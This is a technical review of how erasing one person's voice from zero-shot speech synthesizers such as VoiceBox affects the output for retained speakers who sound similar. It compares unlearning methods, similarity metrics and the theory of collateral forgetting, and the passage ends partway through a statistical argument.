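# When one voice is erased from a speech synthesizer: the effect on people who sound similar

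## What does it mean to erase a voice, and why might other people be affected?

Text-to-speech software reads written text aloud. For a long time it had only one voice or a handful, which its developers had recorded at length. Zero-shot text-to-speech systems can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, even if the speaker never appeared in their training data. The user supplies a text and a short recording of someone talking, called the voice prompt, and the system reads the text in that person's voice.

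The same ability lets a stranger with a clip from a podcast or a voicemail fake a recording of someone saying things they never said. A person who objects can ask the company behind the system to stop imitating them, and privacy law gives some support to such requests. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, includes a right to erasure of personal data. The company can alter the trained model so that it can no longer produce that voice, which researchers call unlearning. Or it can leave the model unchanged and install a speaker filter, which compares every voice prompt with a list of people who have opted out. Either way, the person who opted out becomes an erased speaker, and everyone else whose voice the system should still reproduce is a retained speaker. Retained speakers who sound a lot like the erased one may experience spillover, meaning that they get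 a poor likeness of themselves, garbled speech, or a refusal.

### How the system picks up a voice

Much of the research on erasing voices uses VoiceBox, a system Meta presented in 2023. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced voice unlearning for zero-shot systems. They trained their own copy of VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, which contains about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers.

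VoiceBox represents sound as a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, 100 times a second. During training, the software blanks out a stretch of the spectrogram, and the network learns to fill the gap using the remaining audio and a transcript that gives the phoneme (speech sound) for each time step. Because the filled stretch has to match the voice around it, the network learns to copy that voice without anyone labeling the speaker. To imitate a new person, VoiceBox uses the voice prompt as the surrounding audio and takes the phonemes for the gap from the new text. A smaller network predicts how long each phoneme should last, and another network turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

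The filling starts as random noise, and the network moves it towards speech in small steps according to

$$\frac{d\phi_t}{dt} = v_t(\phi_t,\, y,\, x_{ctx};\, \theta)$$

where $\phi_t$ is the half-finished spectrogram at time $t$, $y$ is the sequence of phonemes, $x_{ctx}$ is the surrounding audio and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. All the information about who should be speaking comes in through $x_{ctx}$. The network receives no name and no account number, only sound, and this matters a good deal for people who resemble an erased speaker.

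### Putting numbers on likeness and clarity

To say whether an imitation succeeded, researchers need a measure of how alike two voices are. They get one from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from a recording. Developers train that network to tell people apart, so recordings by one person land close together in the space of embeddings, and people who sound alike land closer to each other than people who don't. Speaker similarity, or SIM, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$:

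$$\mathrm{SIM} = \frac{e_1^{\top} e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean that they have little in common. For synthesized speech, SIM compares the voice prompt with the output. The scale depends on the embedding model, so a SIM of 0.5 may indicate different degrees of similarity in laboratories that use different models.

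Researchers use the word error rate (WER) to measure whether the speech is intelligible, which SIM doesn't measure. They run a speech recognizer over the output and count the wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the text. The WER was 2.2% even for the recordings of human readers that Kim and colleagues used for testing, which came from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection.

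The two measures have to be read together. One standard unlearning method that Kim and colleagues tried lowered the SIM of erased speakers to 0.179, which on its own looks like a success. But the WER on the same output was 47.2%, because the model had learned to produce noise in response to those prompts.

### Why deleting the recordings does not stop the imitation

The obvious way to make a model forget someone is to delete that person's data and retrain from scratch. In most of machine learning, researchers judge quicker methods against this one. Kim and colleagues tried it with ten randomly chosen LibriHeavy speakers, with about 20 minutes of audio each. The original VoiceBox model imitated them with an average SIM of 0.708, and a new model trained without their recordings still reached 0.687. Further training the original model on everyone else's recordings did about as little, leaving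 SIM at 0.675.

The retrained model's training data doesn't include the ten speakers, but zero-shot systems are good at imitating voices they weren't trained on. The original VoiceBox scored 0.649 on LibriSpeech readers, none of whom were in its training data, and 0.678 on one outside speaker from a different corpus.

A second system behaves the same way. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) continued training F5-TTS, an openly available zero-shot model, on retained speakers only. SIM for ten erased speakers went from 0.657 to 0.656. This test is weak on its own, because the model had already learned from those ten people and further training may not have removed what it learned. Stronger evidence is that unmodified F5-TTS reached a SIM of 0.668 for ten people outside its training data. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), who used a third system, StyleTTS2,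 in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, also hold that removing training examples is insufficient, because a model can imitate voices it was never trained on.

The model uses one general skill to imitate all voices, including those that weren't in its training data, so it has no separate record of the erased speaker that an engineer could delete. Erasing someone means training the model to make an exception for that person's voice. The exception has to depend on how the voice prompt sounds, because the model has no other information about the speaker. I expect this to cause problems for other people who sound similar.

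### The task, stated formally

Kim and colleagues write $S$ for the set of all speakers, $F$ for the erased speakers and $R = S - F$ for the retained ones. The original model is $\theta$ and the altered model is $\theta^-$. Given a voice prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the altered model should satisfy

$$\theta^-(x^r, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=r} \quad \text{for a retained speaker } r$$

$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk\neq f} \quad \text{for an erased speaker } f$$

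where $\hat{x}_y$ is speech that delivers the text $y$ in the voice that the superscript names. In words: retained speakers get their own voice, just as before, and erased speakers get some other voice. Kim and colleagues add that the other voice should vary from one request to the next. If the model merely shifted the erased speaker's pitch by a fixed amount, anyone could shift it back.

*Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which studies removal requests that arrive one after another, defines $S$ as every speaker the model can generate, including people absent from its training data. The set of retained speakers, $R$, then includes practically everyone, and no operator has recordings of them all. An erased speaker's brother belongs to $R$ as fully as a stranger does, so by this definition spillover is a failure even when the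 affected voice closely resembles the erased one.

However, the definition depends on who is speaking, and the model receives only sound. Suppose a recording $x^r$ by the brother differs very little from a recording $x^f$ by the erased speaker. The original model could treat the two almost alike, since the correct outputs were almost alike. The altered model has to produce a very different voice for $x^f$ while keeping its output for $x^r$ the same, so a tiny change in the input must produce a large change in the output. This is possible in principle, but the more similar the two voices are, the more abruptly the output has to change.

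### How far apart real voices lie

How often this happens depends on how voices are spread out. To get a sense of the scale, Kim and colleagues measured SIM between real recordings from LibriSpeech, using 100 pairs in which one person spoke both recordings and 100 pairs with two different people. Same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

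The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues used 200 random LibriSpeech pairs and reported the whiskers of a box plot, which conventionally extend to the most extreme values that are not outliers. The upper whisker for different speakers ended at 0.32, and the lower whisker for the same speaker ended at 0.46. These values became the thresholds for success. Erasure counts as failed if an erased speaker's SIM is above 0.32, and retention counts as failed if the average SIM for retained speakers is below 0.46.

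A SIM score between the marks is weak evidence of whether two recordings come from the same person. A score of 0.40 is low for two recordings of one person and high for recordings of two strangers, so it could come from the erased speaker on a bad line or from somebody else with a similar voice. Real voices do fall in this range. When Kim and colleagues compared LibriSpeech voice prompts with recordings of the speakers they had erased, some pairs scored above 0.40. The boundaries of the range are also approximate, because the whiskers that set them exclude outliers and would shift with a different embedding model.

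The variation within one person's recordings matters as much as the difference between people's voices. An erasure that worked only on typical recordings of the erased speaker would be easy to get around, so an operator has reason to cover untypical ones too, including those with a SIM as low as about 0.46 against a reference recording. This broader coverage makes it more likely that the erasure will also affect other people's voices. With a speaker filter, the operator sets the coverage explicitly through a threshold, whereas in unlearning it results from training and nobody chooses it directly.

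### Why random pairs make voices look better separated than they are

The gap between 0.32 and 0.46 describes randomly paired strangers. Spillover concerns the people who sound most like the erased speaker, and a small random sample will mostly miss them. If, for illustration, one stranger in a thousand scored above 0.40 against a given erased speaker, a sample of 100 different-speaker pairs would contain no such case about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). A service with a million users would still have about a thousand such users for each person it erased.

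Relatives' voices are even closer, and random pairs of speakers rarely include relatives. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) tested how well speaker embeddings separate family members, using recordings of public figures with known relatives. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system mistakes different people for one person as often as it fails to recognize the same person. With ReDimNet, the best of three embedding models, the rate was 5.26% when the different people were unrelated and 9.83% when they were related. Two sisters or two brothers were harder to tell apart than a brother and a sister.

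The equal error rate over all comparisons was 5.41%, barely above the rate for unrelated people, because relatives made up only 3.4% of the different-person comparisons. The pooled figure therefore hides the rate for relatives, which was nearly twice as high.

Twins are the extreme case. *Automatic speaker recognition of spanish siblings* reported that similarity scores were highest for identical twins, followed by fraternal twins, other brothers and unrelated speakers. The equal error rate for identical twins was 9.9%. In *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024) also found identical twins a substantial challenge for a more recent recognizer, in a sample of 20 men. None of these rates can be converted to a SIM on the LibriSpeech scale, because the systems and recordings differ, and the studies tested recognition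 of real speech rather than synthesis. They do show that some pairs of people sound more alike to a recognizer than strangers usually do, though less alike than two recordings of the same person.

Impressionists are a less clear case. In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) searched 7,365 speakers for the closest matches to six recruits, then asked the recruits to imitate their matches. The imitations generally did not bring the recruits' scores closer to the target's. According to research reviewed in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), professionals may do better than amateurs, and an impersonator is more likely to fool a recognizer when the two voices are already similar. On this evidence, natural resemblance matters more than acting skill, at least for embeddings. A random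 sample of audiobook readers, each speaking in their own manner, captures neither close resemblance nor skilled imitation.

Kim and colleagues noted this difficulty when they proposed the task. In the impact statement of their 2025 paper, they write that deciding how to treat similar voices "raises complex questions", and that protecting one individual's privacy could "unintentionally restrict beneficial TTS capabilities to others whose voices resemble the forget set" (the erased speakers). Those other people did not request erasure, and may not know that someone with a similar voice has opted out.

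## How does removing one voice change the output for other speakers?

Unlearning methods train the finished model further. They differ in what, if anything, replaces the erased voice and in how they try to keep the other voices the same. Both choices affect the output for the remaining speakers.

Several methods reuse VoiceBox's own training loss, which is roughly

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert m\odot\big(u_t-v_t(w,\,y,\,x_{ctx};\,\theta)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

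Here $w$ is a half-finished spectrogram, $u_t$ is the direction it should move to become the target recording, and $v_t$ is the direction the network predicts. The mask $m$ limits the comparison to the stretch the software has blanked out. In ordinary training, the target recording and the surrounding audio $x_{ctx}$ come from the same person.

### Pushing the model away from the erased voice

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way for the erased speaker's recordings:

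$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\, x^f, y^f)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Kim and colleagues tried this on VoiceBox under the name "negative gradient". They used only the erased speakers' recordings, so nothing in the training kept other voices in place.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point here because a squared error can rise without limit. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates and chose the smallest, one ten-thousandth of the peak rate in the original training. The gradient still became unbounded and the model failed.

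The method also doesn't train the network to change only the voice. A mispronounced vowel raises the loss just as a different timbre does, so training can raise the loss by making the network worse at producing speech. The output then gets worse for retained speakers, whether or not they sound like the erased one. Their average speaker similarity (SIM) fell from 0.649 to 0.437, and their word error rate (WER) rose from 2.1% to 6.1%.

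The other standard method that Kim and colleagues tried uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the altered model $\theta^-$ with the original $\theta$, keeping the two close on retained speakers and driving them apart on erased ones:

$$L_{KL}=\lambda\, KL\big(\theta(x^r,y^r)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^r,y^r)\big)-(1-\lambda)\,KL\big(\theta(x^f,y^f)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^f,y^f)\big)$$

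The first term should protect retained speakers, but the second is subtracted and has no upper limit, so the total can keep falling while the first gets worse. With $\lambda = 0.5$, retained speakers had a SIM of 0.408, lower than under gradient ascent, which had no protective term. The two-term method also taught the model to produce noise for erased speakers. Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to the original training, which entangles a speaker's style with the content of the speech. If the objective only rewards making the output different, the content can change along with the voice.

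### Giving the model another voice to produce

In Kim and colleagues' own two methods, the new output should be clear speech in some other voice, which varies from request to request. Training for this requires examples in which a different speaker reads the same text as the erased speaker, with every speech sound falling at the same moment. Such pairs don't occur naturally.

Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) uses only real recordings. The software joins a clip of the erased speaker end to end with a clip of a random retained speaker, along with their texts. It then blanks out the retained speaker's entire clip and trains the network to fill it in. The correct output is therefore in a different voice from the erased speaker's audio next to the gap. Because the retained speaker changes from one example to the next, the network learns not to base its output voice on the erased speaker's prompt.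 Two in ten training samples have this form, and the rest are ordinary gap-filling with retained speakers.

Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) manufactures the missing pairs. If the original VoiceBox receives a text but no voice prompt, it still produces speech, in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. TGU uses a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, in this way:

1. The software picks a recording $x^f$ of the erased speaker, with its text and phoneme timing $y$.
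2. The teacher receives only $y$ and generates $\bar{x}=\theta(y)$, which has the right words and timing in a random voice.
3. The model being altered receives both $x^f$ and $y$, and training moves its output towards $\bar{x}$.

For retained speakers, the training continues with real recordings and the original loss. The full objective is

$$L_{total}=\lambda\,L_{remain}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{forget},\qquad \lambda=0.2$$

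Read literally, this gives the forget loss four times the weight of the retain loss. However, Kim and colleagues also state that they drew erased speakers' samples only 20% of the time. If both settings apply, the two losses contribute about equally to the average update, since $0.8\times0.2=0.2\times0.8$. The two figures of 0.2 may instead describe the same setting. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which reading is correct, because the balance between the two losses is the main control over how strongly training preserves the retained voices.

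SGU and TGU differ most in the pairs they train on, and Kim and colleagues use this to explain why SGU harms the output for retained speakers more. VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the audio on both sides. In an SGU pair the whole retained clip is blank, so the network has context on only one side, and that context is in the wrong voice. Blanking out the middle of the joined recording instead wouldn't help, because the network would then learn to switch between two speakers with different tempo and rhythm. TGU avoids the problem because its target matches the erased speaker's recording moment by moment, so the software can put the gap anywhere.

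Retained speakers' voices may also change because a request to imitate a voice with VoiceBox looks much like an SGU pair, with a voice prompt on one side and a gap on the other. A network that learns to associate this layout with a change of voice would change the voice for retained speakers too. Nobody has tested this directly, but results on F5-TTS are consistent with it. Lee and colleagues applied SGU to that system and concluded that it "generates random voice for both retain and opt-out speakers". SIM for retained speakers dropped from 0.678 to 0.290, while their WER rose only from 1.95% to 2.12%. The altered model still produced clear speech but had largely stopped following the voice prompt.

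TGU's retain loss has a weakness that particularly affects similar speakers, because it draws on recordings of retained speakers in general, and very few of them sound like the person being erased. If one stranger in a thousand counts as similar, as in the earlier illustration, LibriHeavy's 7,000 or so speakers would include about seven such people. If all retained speakers contributed equally, those seven would supply about 0.08% of the training samples, against 20% for a single erased speaker. The network would then train on 250 examples of a voice it should not copy for every example of a nearly identical voice it should copy. If ten erased speakers shared the 20%, the ratio for each would be 25 to one. Whether so few examples of similar voices are enough depends on how sharply the network can tell the voices apart.

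### Redirecting the style vector in StyleTTS2

StyleTTS2 has separate modules for reading the text, representing the speaking style, and turning both into sound. Its diffusion module generates a vector that carries the speaker's identity into the output. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained only this module and froze the others to avoid damaging the system's other abilities. Because the rest of the system, including the decoder, is unchanged, any harm to retained speakers has to come through the vector.

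In their training, each example starts with a target vector from a retained speaker. Half of the time, the software swaps the retained speaker's prompt for a prompt from an erased speaker and leaves the target unchanged. The loss is the squared distance between the vector that the module produces and the target:

$$L_{poison}=\lVert z_{student}-z_{target}\rVert^2$$

Training makes erased speakers' prompts produce retained speakers' style vectors, while retained speakers' prompts should still produce their own. In teacher-guided poisoning, the StyleTTS2 adaptation of TGU, a frozen copy of the original diffusion module generates the target vector. In encoder-guided poisoning, StyleTTS2's style encoder computes the target from a real recording.

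The source of the training target affected retained speakers. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues erased 15 people, retained speakers kept their original average SIM of 0.87 under encoder-guided poisoning but fell to 0.81 under teacher-guided poisoning. (These scores come from a different embedding model and aren't comparable with those for VoiceBox.) The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the teacher's generated vectors, which a student of the same size gains nothing from copying. If they are right, some of the loss comes from training everyone on slightly wrong targets, not from resemblance to an erased speaker.

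Neither version contains anything that penalizes the module for staying close to the erased voice, apart from the pull of the new target. Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore tried adding a triplet loss, which compares the output with two reference points at once:

$$L_{triplet}=\Big[\lVert z_{student}-z_{target}\rVert^2-\lVert z_{student}-z_{neg}\rVert^2+\beta\Big]_+$$

The vector $z_{neg}$ comes from an erased speaker, and the brackets mean that negative values count as zero. The penalty disappears once the output is closer to the target than to the erased voice by the margin $\beta$, set to 0.3. To spare retained speakers, this loss was applied only to prompts from erased speakers.

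The formula allows the output to overshoot. Lertpetchpun and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight. For as long as the triplet loss is above zero, their sum is then smallest at

$$z_{student}=2\,z_{target}-z_{neg}$$

This point is as far beyond the target as the erased speaker's vector is in front of it. With a single target well away from the erased voice, the penalty switches off before the vector overshoots. But the actual targets are random retained speakers, some of whom may sound like the erased one, and a single output can't match them all. So training can push the vector past the target voices, into a region that may contain no real voices.

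*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) uses a similar push to remove speakers from a speech recognizer. The method finds the center of each erased speaker's embeddings, then trains the encoder to move that speaker's recordings away from it. A recognizer only has to produce text, so an embedding that resembles no real person does no harm as long as the transcript is still accurate. A synthesizer's decoder, however, has to turn the displaced embedding into a voice.

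### Why the damage reaches other people

Part of the harm happens because all voices share the same weights. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues tried to undo an erasure. They took a model altered by TGU and trained it in the normal way on the ten erased speakers, with 15 minutes of audio each. The erased voices came back, with a SIM of 0.735, but everyone else's SIM fell from 0.631 to 0.303. Training on only ten people's speech had overwritten much of the model's ability to imitate anyone else, though it wasn't meant to remove any voices.

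Erasing one voice can also bring back another that was erased earlier. In the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, TGU lowered one speaker's SIM from 0.721 to 0.164. When they then erased a second person without using the first one's recordings again, the first speaker's SIM rose back to 0.612. They argue that the retain loss caused this by strengthening imitation in general, which revived a voice that no longer had a forget loss acting on it. They also tried restricting each update to the 30% of weights that mattered most for the new speaker and least for retained and previously erased ones. After the third request, the first two speakers' SIMs were still 0.334 and 0.397, above the threshold for successful erasure.

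Shared weights can affect even speech generated without a voice prompt. Kim and colleagues had the original VoiceBox and the TGU version generate speech from text alone, then compared the results with real speech using the Fréchet Speech Distance, where lower values indicate more natural and more varied output. The distance rose from 170.2 to 177.8 after unlearning, compared with 164.4 between two halves of the real recordings. The change is small, but confusion between voice prompts can't explain it.

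A different harm occurs when the model applies its new response to the wrong people. TGU also suppressed erased speakers' voices when Kim and colleagues tested it on held-out recordings, so the response extends beyond the clips used in training. How far it extends depends on the training examples, which may include almost none from people who sound like the erased speaker.

Changes in SIM during training hint at how this happens. Kim and colleagues measured it at every tenth of the run. For erased speakers, SIM dropped quickly within the first tenth. For retained speakers, it also dropped early on, but then recovered over the rest of the run. This would be expected if the model first learned a broad change, such as relying less on the voice prompt, and later learned to confine it to the erased speakers. The averages can't show whether similar speakers, who would presumably recover last, recovered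 fully. The early dip might also just be a general disturbance from restarting the training.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues conjecture another possible cause, which is that the triplet loss forces vectors off the "manifold" of natural speaking styles, the region that real voices occupy, and the decoder produces poor speech because it has never had to decode such vectors. Their results for a single erased speaker fit this account, though nobody has checked where the vectors went. Adding the triplet loss to encoder-guided poisoning lowered that speaker's SIM from 0.77 to 0.48, but WER rose from 3.00% to 7.86%, and an automatic rating of naturalness on a five-point scale fell from 4.29 to 3.38. This degradation was in the erased speaker's speech, while the average retained speaker's WER was practically the same with the triplet loss (2.89%) as without it (2.90%). The mechanism would hurt a similar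 speaker only if the model also treated that person's prompt like the erased speaker's. Their speech would then be distorted as well as in another voice.

Each of these causes should affect the output differently. Damage through shared weights should appear in the output for people who sound nothing like the erased speaker. A response that generalizes too far should produce clear speech in the wrong voice. This should be most common among speakers similar to the erased one, unless the response has spread to everyone, as SGU's may have on F5-TTS. Output from outside the range of natural voices should sound bad and be hard to transcribe. A method can cause all three effects at once, and an average SIM for retained speakers does not separate them.

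### A geometric example

A simplified model gives a feel for how harm could depend on resemblance. Suppose that a system represents every voice as a vector of length 1, and that erasing someone means deleting one direction, $u$, which is the erased speaker's own vector. Let $v$ be another person's vector, and let $r$ be the cosine between the two. Part of $v$ lies along $u$ and has length $r$. Deleting the direction leaves

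$$v' = v - r\,u$$

By Pythagoras, $v'$ has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is also its cosine with the original $v$. For someone with $r=0.3$, the cosine is 0.95, so the voice is nearly intact. The cosine drops to 0.80 for $r=0.6$ and to 0.44 for $r=0.9$. The loss is only about $r^2/2$ when $r$ is small, so it stays slight over most of the range before becoming steep.

In the example, the other person also loses everything that their voice has in common with the erased one. If $r=0.9$ for a sister of the erased speaker, her vector keeps only the part that sets her apart from her sibling. Deleting more directions removes more of the voice. When the directions are perpendicular to one another, their squared cosines with $v$ add up, so deleting ten directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with $v$ leaves a vector whose cosine with $v$ is $\sqrt{1-0.9}\approx0.32$. A person could therefore lose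 much of their voice without closely resembling any single erased speaker.

This is a simplified model, not a measurement. The training methods don't delete a direction, and they usually include a retain loss that counteracts this kind of damage. $r$ also differs from SIM, which doesn't measure anything inside the synthesizer. The closest real counterpart is Lee and colleagues' activation steering, which subtracts 1.2 times the component along an identity direction while the system generates speech, but only for people on the opt-out list.

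### The theory of collateral forgetting

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove that resemblance matters in a similar way for some simple machine-learning models. They call damage to examples that nobody asked to delete "collateral forgetting" and measure it against a model retrained without the deleted data.

Their first result concerns gradient ascent in linear regression, where the model predicts a number from the inner product of its weights and a feature vector. The engineer wants to remove one data point with features $x_f$. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the model's error on that point by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$, so the error grows exponentially. The same step changes the error on any retained point $x_q$ by

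$$2\eta\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle \times (\text{current error on } x_f)$$

If the two feature vectors are perpendicular, the inner product is zero and the retained point is unaffected. If they overlap, the retained point takes on a share of the growing error. Dolgova and Stich show that its expected squared loss, in excess of the retrained model's, is

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\cdot c\,\sigma^2$$

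plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the deleted point and the length of the process but not on $x_q$. For vectors of length 1, a neighbor with a cosine of 0.9 suffers nine times as much excess loss as one with a cosine of 0.3. The runaway error also suggests why gradient ascent was so unstable on VoiceBox, although a large neural network needn't follow the same formula.

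SGU and TGU are closer to random labeling, another method that Dolgova and Stich analyze. Random labeling keeps the deleted examples but trains the model on random answers to them. For logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, they show that the disturbance reaches a retained example through that example's projection onto the span of the deleted examples, which is every direction that can be made by combining the deleted feature vectors. As in the geometric example with several directions, the effect depends on the retained example's overlap with the whole deleted set, not just with its nearest member.

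They then ask whether training on retained data repairs the damage. In their model, it can fully restore agreement with the retrained model on the retained examples used in that training. Other examples have no such guarantee, and can stay wrong to the extent that they have components in the deleted span. This matters for voices because almost all of a zero-shot system's retained speakers are absent from its training data. If the result carried over, the retain loss would protect LibriHeavy's readers better than someone outside the dataset who sounds like the erased speaker.

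Dolgova and Stich trace the problem to what they call target mismatch. Random answers conflict with what a retrained model would predict for the deleted examples, and the conflict also affects similar examples. They propose choosing answers closer to the retrained model's. But a retrained speech synthesizer would still imitate the erased speaker, as VoiceBox did, so answers close to its output would bring the voice back. Erasing a voice therefore requires a mismatch, and training can only limit how far its effects spread.

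The experiments in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* support the theory, but they are all on images. After the handwritten digit 9 was removed, accuracy fell more for digits that the network represented as similar to a 9. In another test, Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the pictures of couches from a training set with 100 kinds of object. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 98.6% on all the retained training pictures but only 66.6% on the remaining couches. A retrained model scored 99.9% and 99.7%. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models, where forgetting did more damage to retained facts that were close to the forgotten ones.

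Neither paper tests speech. The proofs are for linear and logistic regression, and the image networks choose among fixed labels, whereas a synthesizer generates thousands of numbers for each second of audio. Researchers could still test two of the theory's predictions in speech. The loss among retained speakers should increase with their similarity to the erased ones, and more training on other people's recordings should not remove it entirely. Kim and colleagues compared loss with similarity for TGU a year before the theory appeared and did not find the increase.

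## Have similar speakers been tested, and what was found?

Only one published experiment so far seems to have looked at similar speakers separately. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether altered versions of VoiceBox could still imitate people who sound like one of the ten erased speakers. The models imitated similar speakers no worse than other retained speakers under TGU, but worse under each of the other three methods.

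The voice prompts were three-second clips of LibriSpeech readers. The researchers computed the speaker similarity (SIM) between each prompt and recordings of the erased speakers. A prompt counted as similar if it scored above 0.40 against any of those recordings. They gave the similar prompts to the original model and four altered ones, and measured how closely each output matched its prompt.

### How much likeness similar speakers lost

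The table compares the results with the averages for all retained prompts and for the erased speakers. The SIM scores come from the paper, and the losses are calculated from them. Each loss is the original model's SIM minus the altered model's. The extra loss is the loss for similar prompts minus the loss for all retained prompts.

| Model | SIM, erased speakers | SIM, all retained prompts | SIM, similar prompts | Loss, all retained | Loss, similar | Extra loss |
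|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.637 | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 0.393 | 0.212 | 0.244 | 0.032 |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.316 | 0.241 | 0.321 | 0.080 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 0.411 | 0.126 | 0.226 | 0.100 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.622 | 0.018 | 0.015 | −0.003 |

Under SGU, SIM fell nearly twice as much for similar prompts as for the average retained prompt. Similar prompts scored 0.411, below the 0.46 threshold under which the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues counts retention as failed. The average for all retained prompts was 0.523, so an operator who checked only the average would have passed the model. Under the KL method, similar prompts scored 0.316, which is below the 2026 study's 0.32 threshold for successful erasure, although nobody had asked to erase those people. The scores are comparable because both studies use the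 same embedding model.

Gradient ascent lowered the score for prompts from similar speakers to 0.393, slightly below the score for the erased speakers. It did almost as much damage to everyone else, so resemblance explains little of the loss. The general damage to VoiceBox probably outweighed any stronger link between resemblance and loss that Dolgova and Stich's result for linear regression might suggest.

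These figures slightly understate the effect of resemblance, because the average for all retained prompts includes the similar ones. For example, if a tenth of the prompts were similar, their extra loss under SGU relative to the other nine tenths would be $0.100/0.9\approx0.111$.

For TGU, the extra loss of −0.003 is too small to mean that similar speakers had an advantage. Average SIM for retained prompts differed by more than that between two models that Kim and colleagues trained without any objective aimed at erasing a speaker. It was 0.643 for the model retrained from scratch and 0.658 for the one trained further on retained speakers.

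The few similar voices in TGU's training data were apparently enough to protect speakers this similar to the erased one. SGU used the same pool of retained speakers, so a shortage of similar voices can't fully explain why it did worse.

The average loss under TGU could include a few complete failures, but not many. If some similar prompts had dropped from 0.637 to 0.169, the level of the erased speakers, and the others hadn't changed, an average loss of 0.015 would mean that $0.015/0.468$, or about 3%, of the similar prompts had failed. More could have failed only if others had improved. The same calculation for SGU gives 51%.

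Human listeners also noticed SGU's effect on retained speakers in general. Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate how alike the prompt and the output sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47 for the original model, 4.67 for TGU and 3.12 for SGU. The paper gives no separate ratings for prompts from speakers who sound like an erased speaker.

### Whether the speech stayed clear

Kim and colleagues also report the word error rate (WER) for both sets of prompts:

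| Source of the speech | WER, all retained prompts (%) | WER, similar prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2 | 2.94 |
| Original | 2.1 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.1 | 6.67 |
| KL divergence | 5.2 | 8.78 |
| SGU | 2.6 | 5.70 |
| TGU | 2.5 | 4.70 |

Even the original model made more than twice as many errors on the similar prompts as on retained prompts overall. Erasure can't be the reason, because the original model still imitates everyone. Difficult texts don't explain much of the gap either, because the real recordings were only slightly harder to transcribe than usual. The group may have been small enough for a few garbled outputs to raise the average.

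A better comparison therefore uses the same prompts for each model. SGU raised the WER for similar prompts by 0.74 percentage points, while TGU lowered it by 0.26. In a test of 1,000 words, TGU's decrease amounts to fewer than three errors, which is too few to show that it makes similar speakers easier to understand.

Under SGU, WER rose slightly and SIM fell sharply for similar speakers, so they mostly got clear speech that sounded less like them. This is the expected result if the model's response to erased speakers spread to people who resemble them. The KL method raised WER by 3.82 points for similar prompts and by 3.1 points for all retained prompts. Some of the noise it produces for erased speakers may have reached similar speakers, but the difference between the two increases is small.

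### The correlation test for TGU

The cut-off of 0.40 divides a continuous range of resemblance into two groups. To use the whole range, Kim and colleagues calculated each retained prompt's highest SIM with any erased speaker's prompt, and its SIM with the speech that TGU produced from it. The correlation between the two was $r = 0.1396$ ($p = 0.0003$).

A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, here about 2%. The p-value means that if the two numbers were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Kim and colleagues conclude that TGU's output is generally independent of how much a retained speaker resembles an erased one. They argue that the correlation would have been strongly negative if the model had treated retained speakers as erased ones.

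They don't give the number of prompts, but $r$ and $p$ together imply it. The usual test for a correlation uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and a two-sided p-value of 0.0003 corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.6, which makes $n$ roughly 660. That is a fair number of recordings, but this part of LibriSpeech has only 40 readers. Clips of the same reader tend to get similar scores, so they don't count as independent observations. The true uncertainty is greater than the p-value suggests.

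A bigger problem is that the test uses TGU's SIM itself and not the change from the original model. Let $x$ be a prompt's resemblance to an erased speaker, $o$ the SIM that the original model achieves on the prompt, and $d$ the loss caused by erasure. TGU's SIM is then $o-d$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,o-d)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,o)-\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,d)$$

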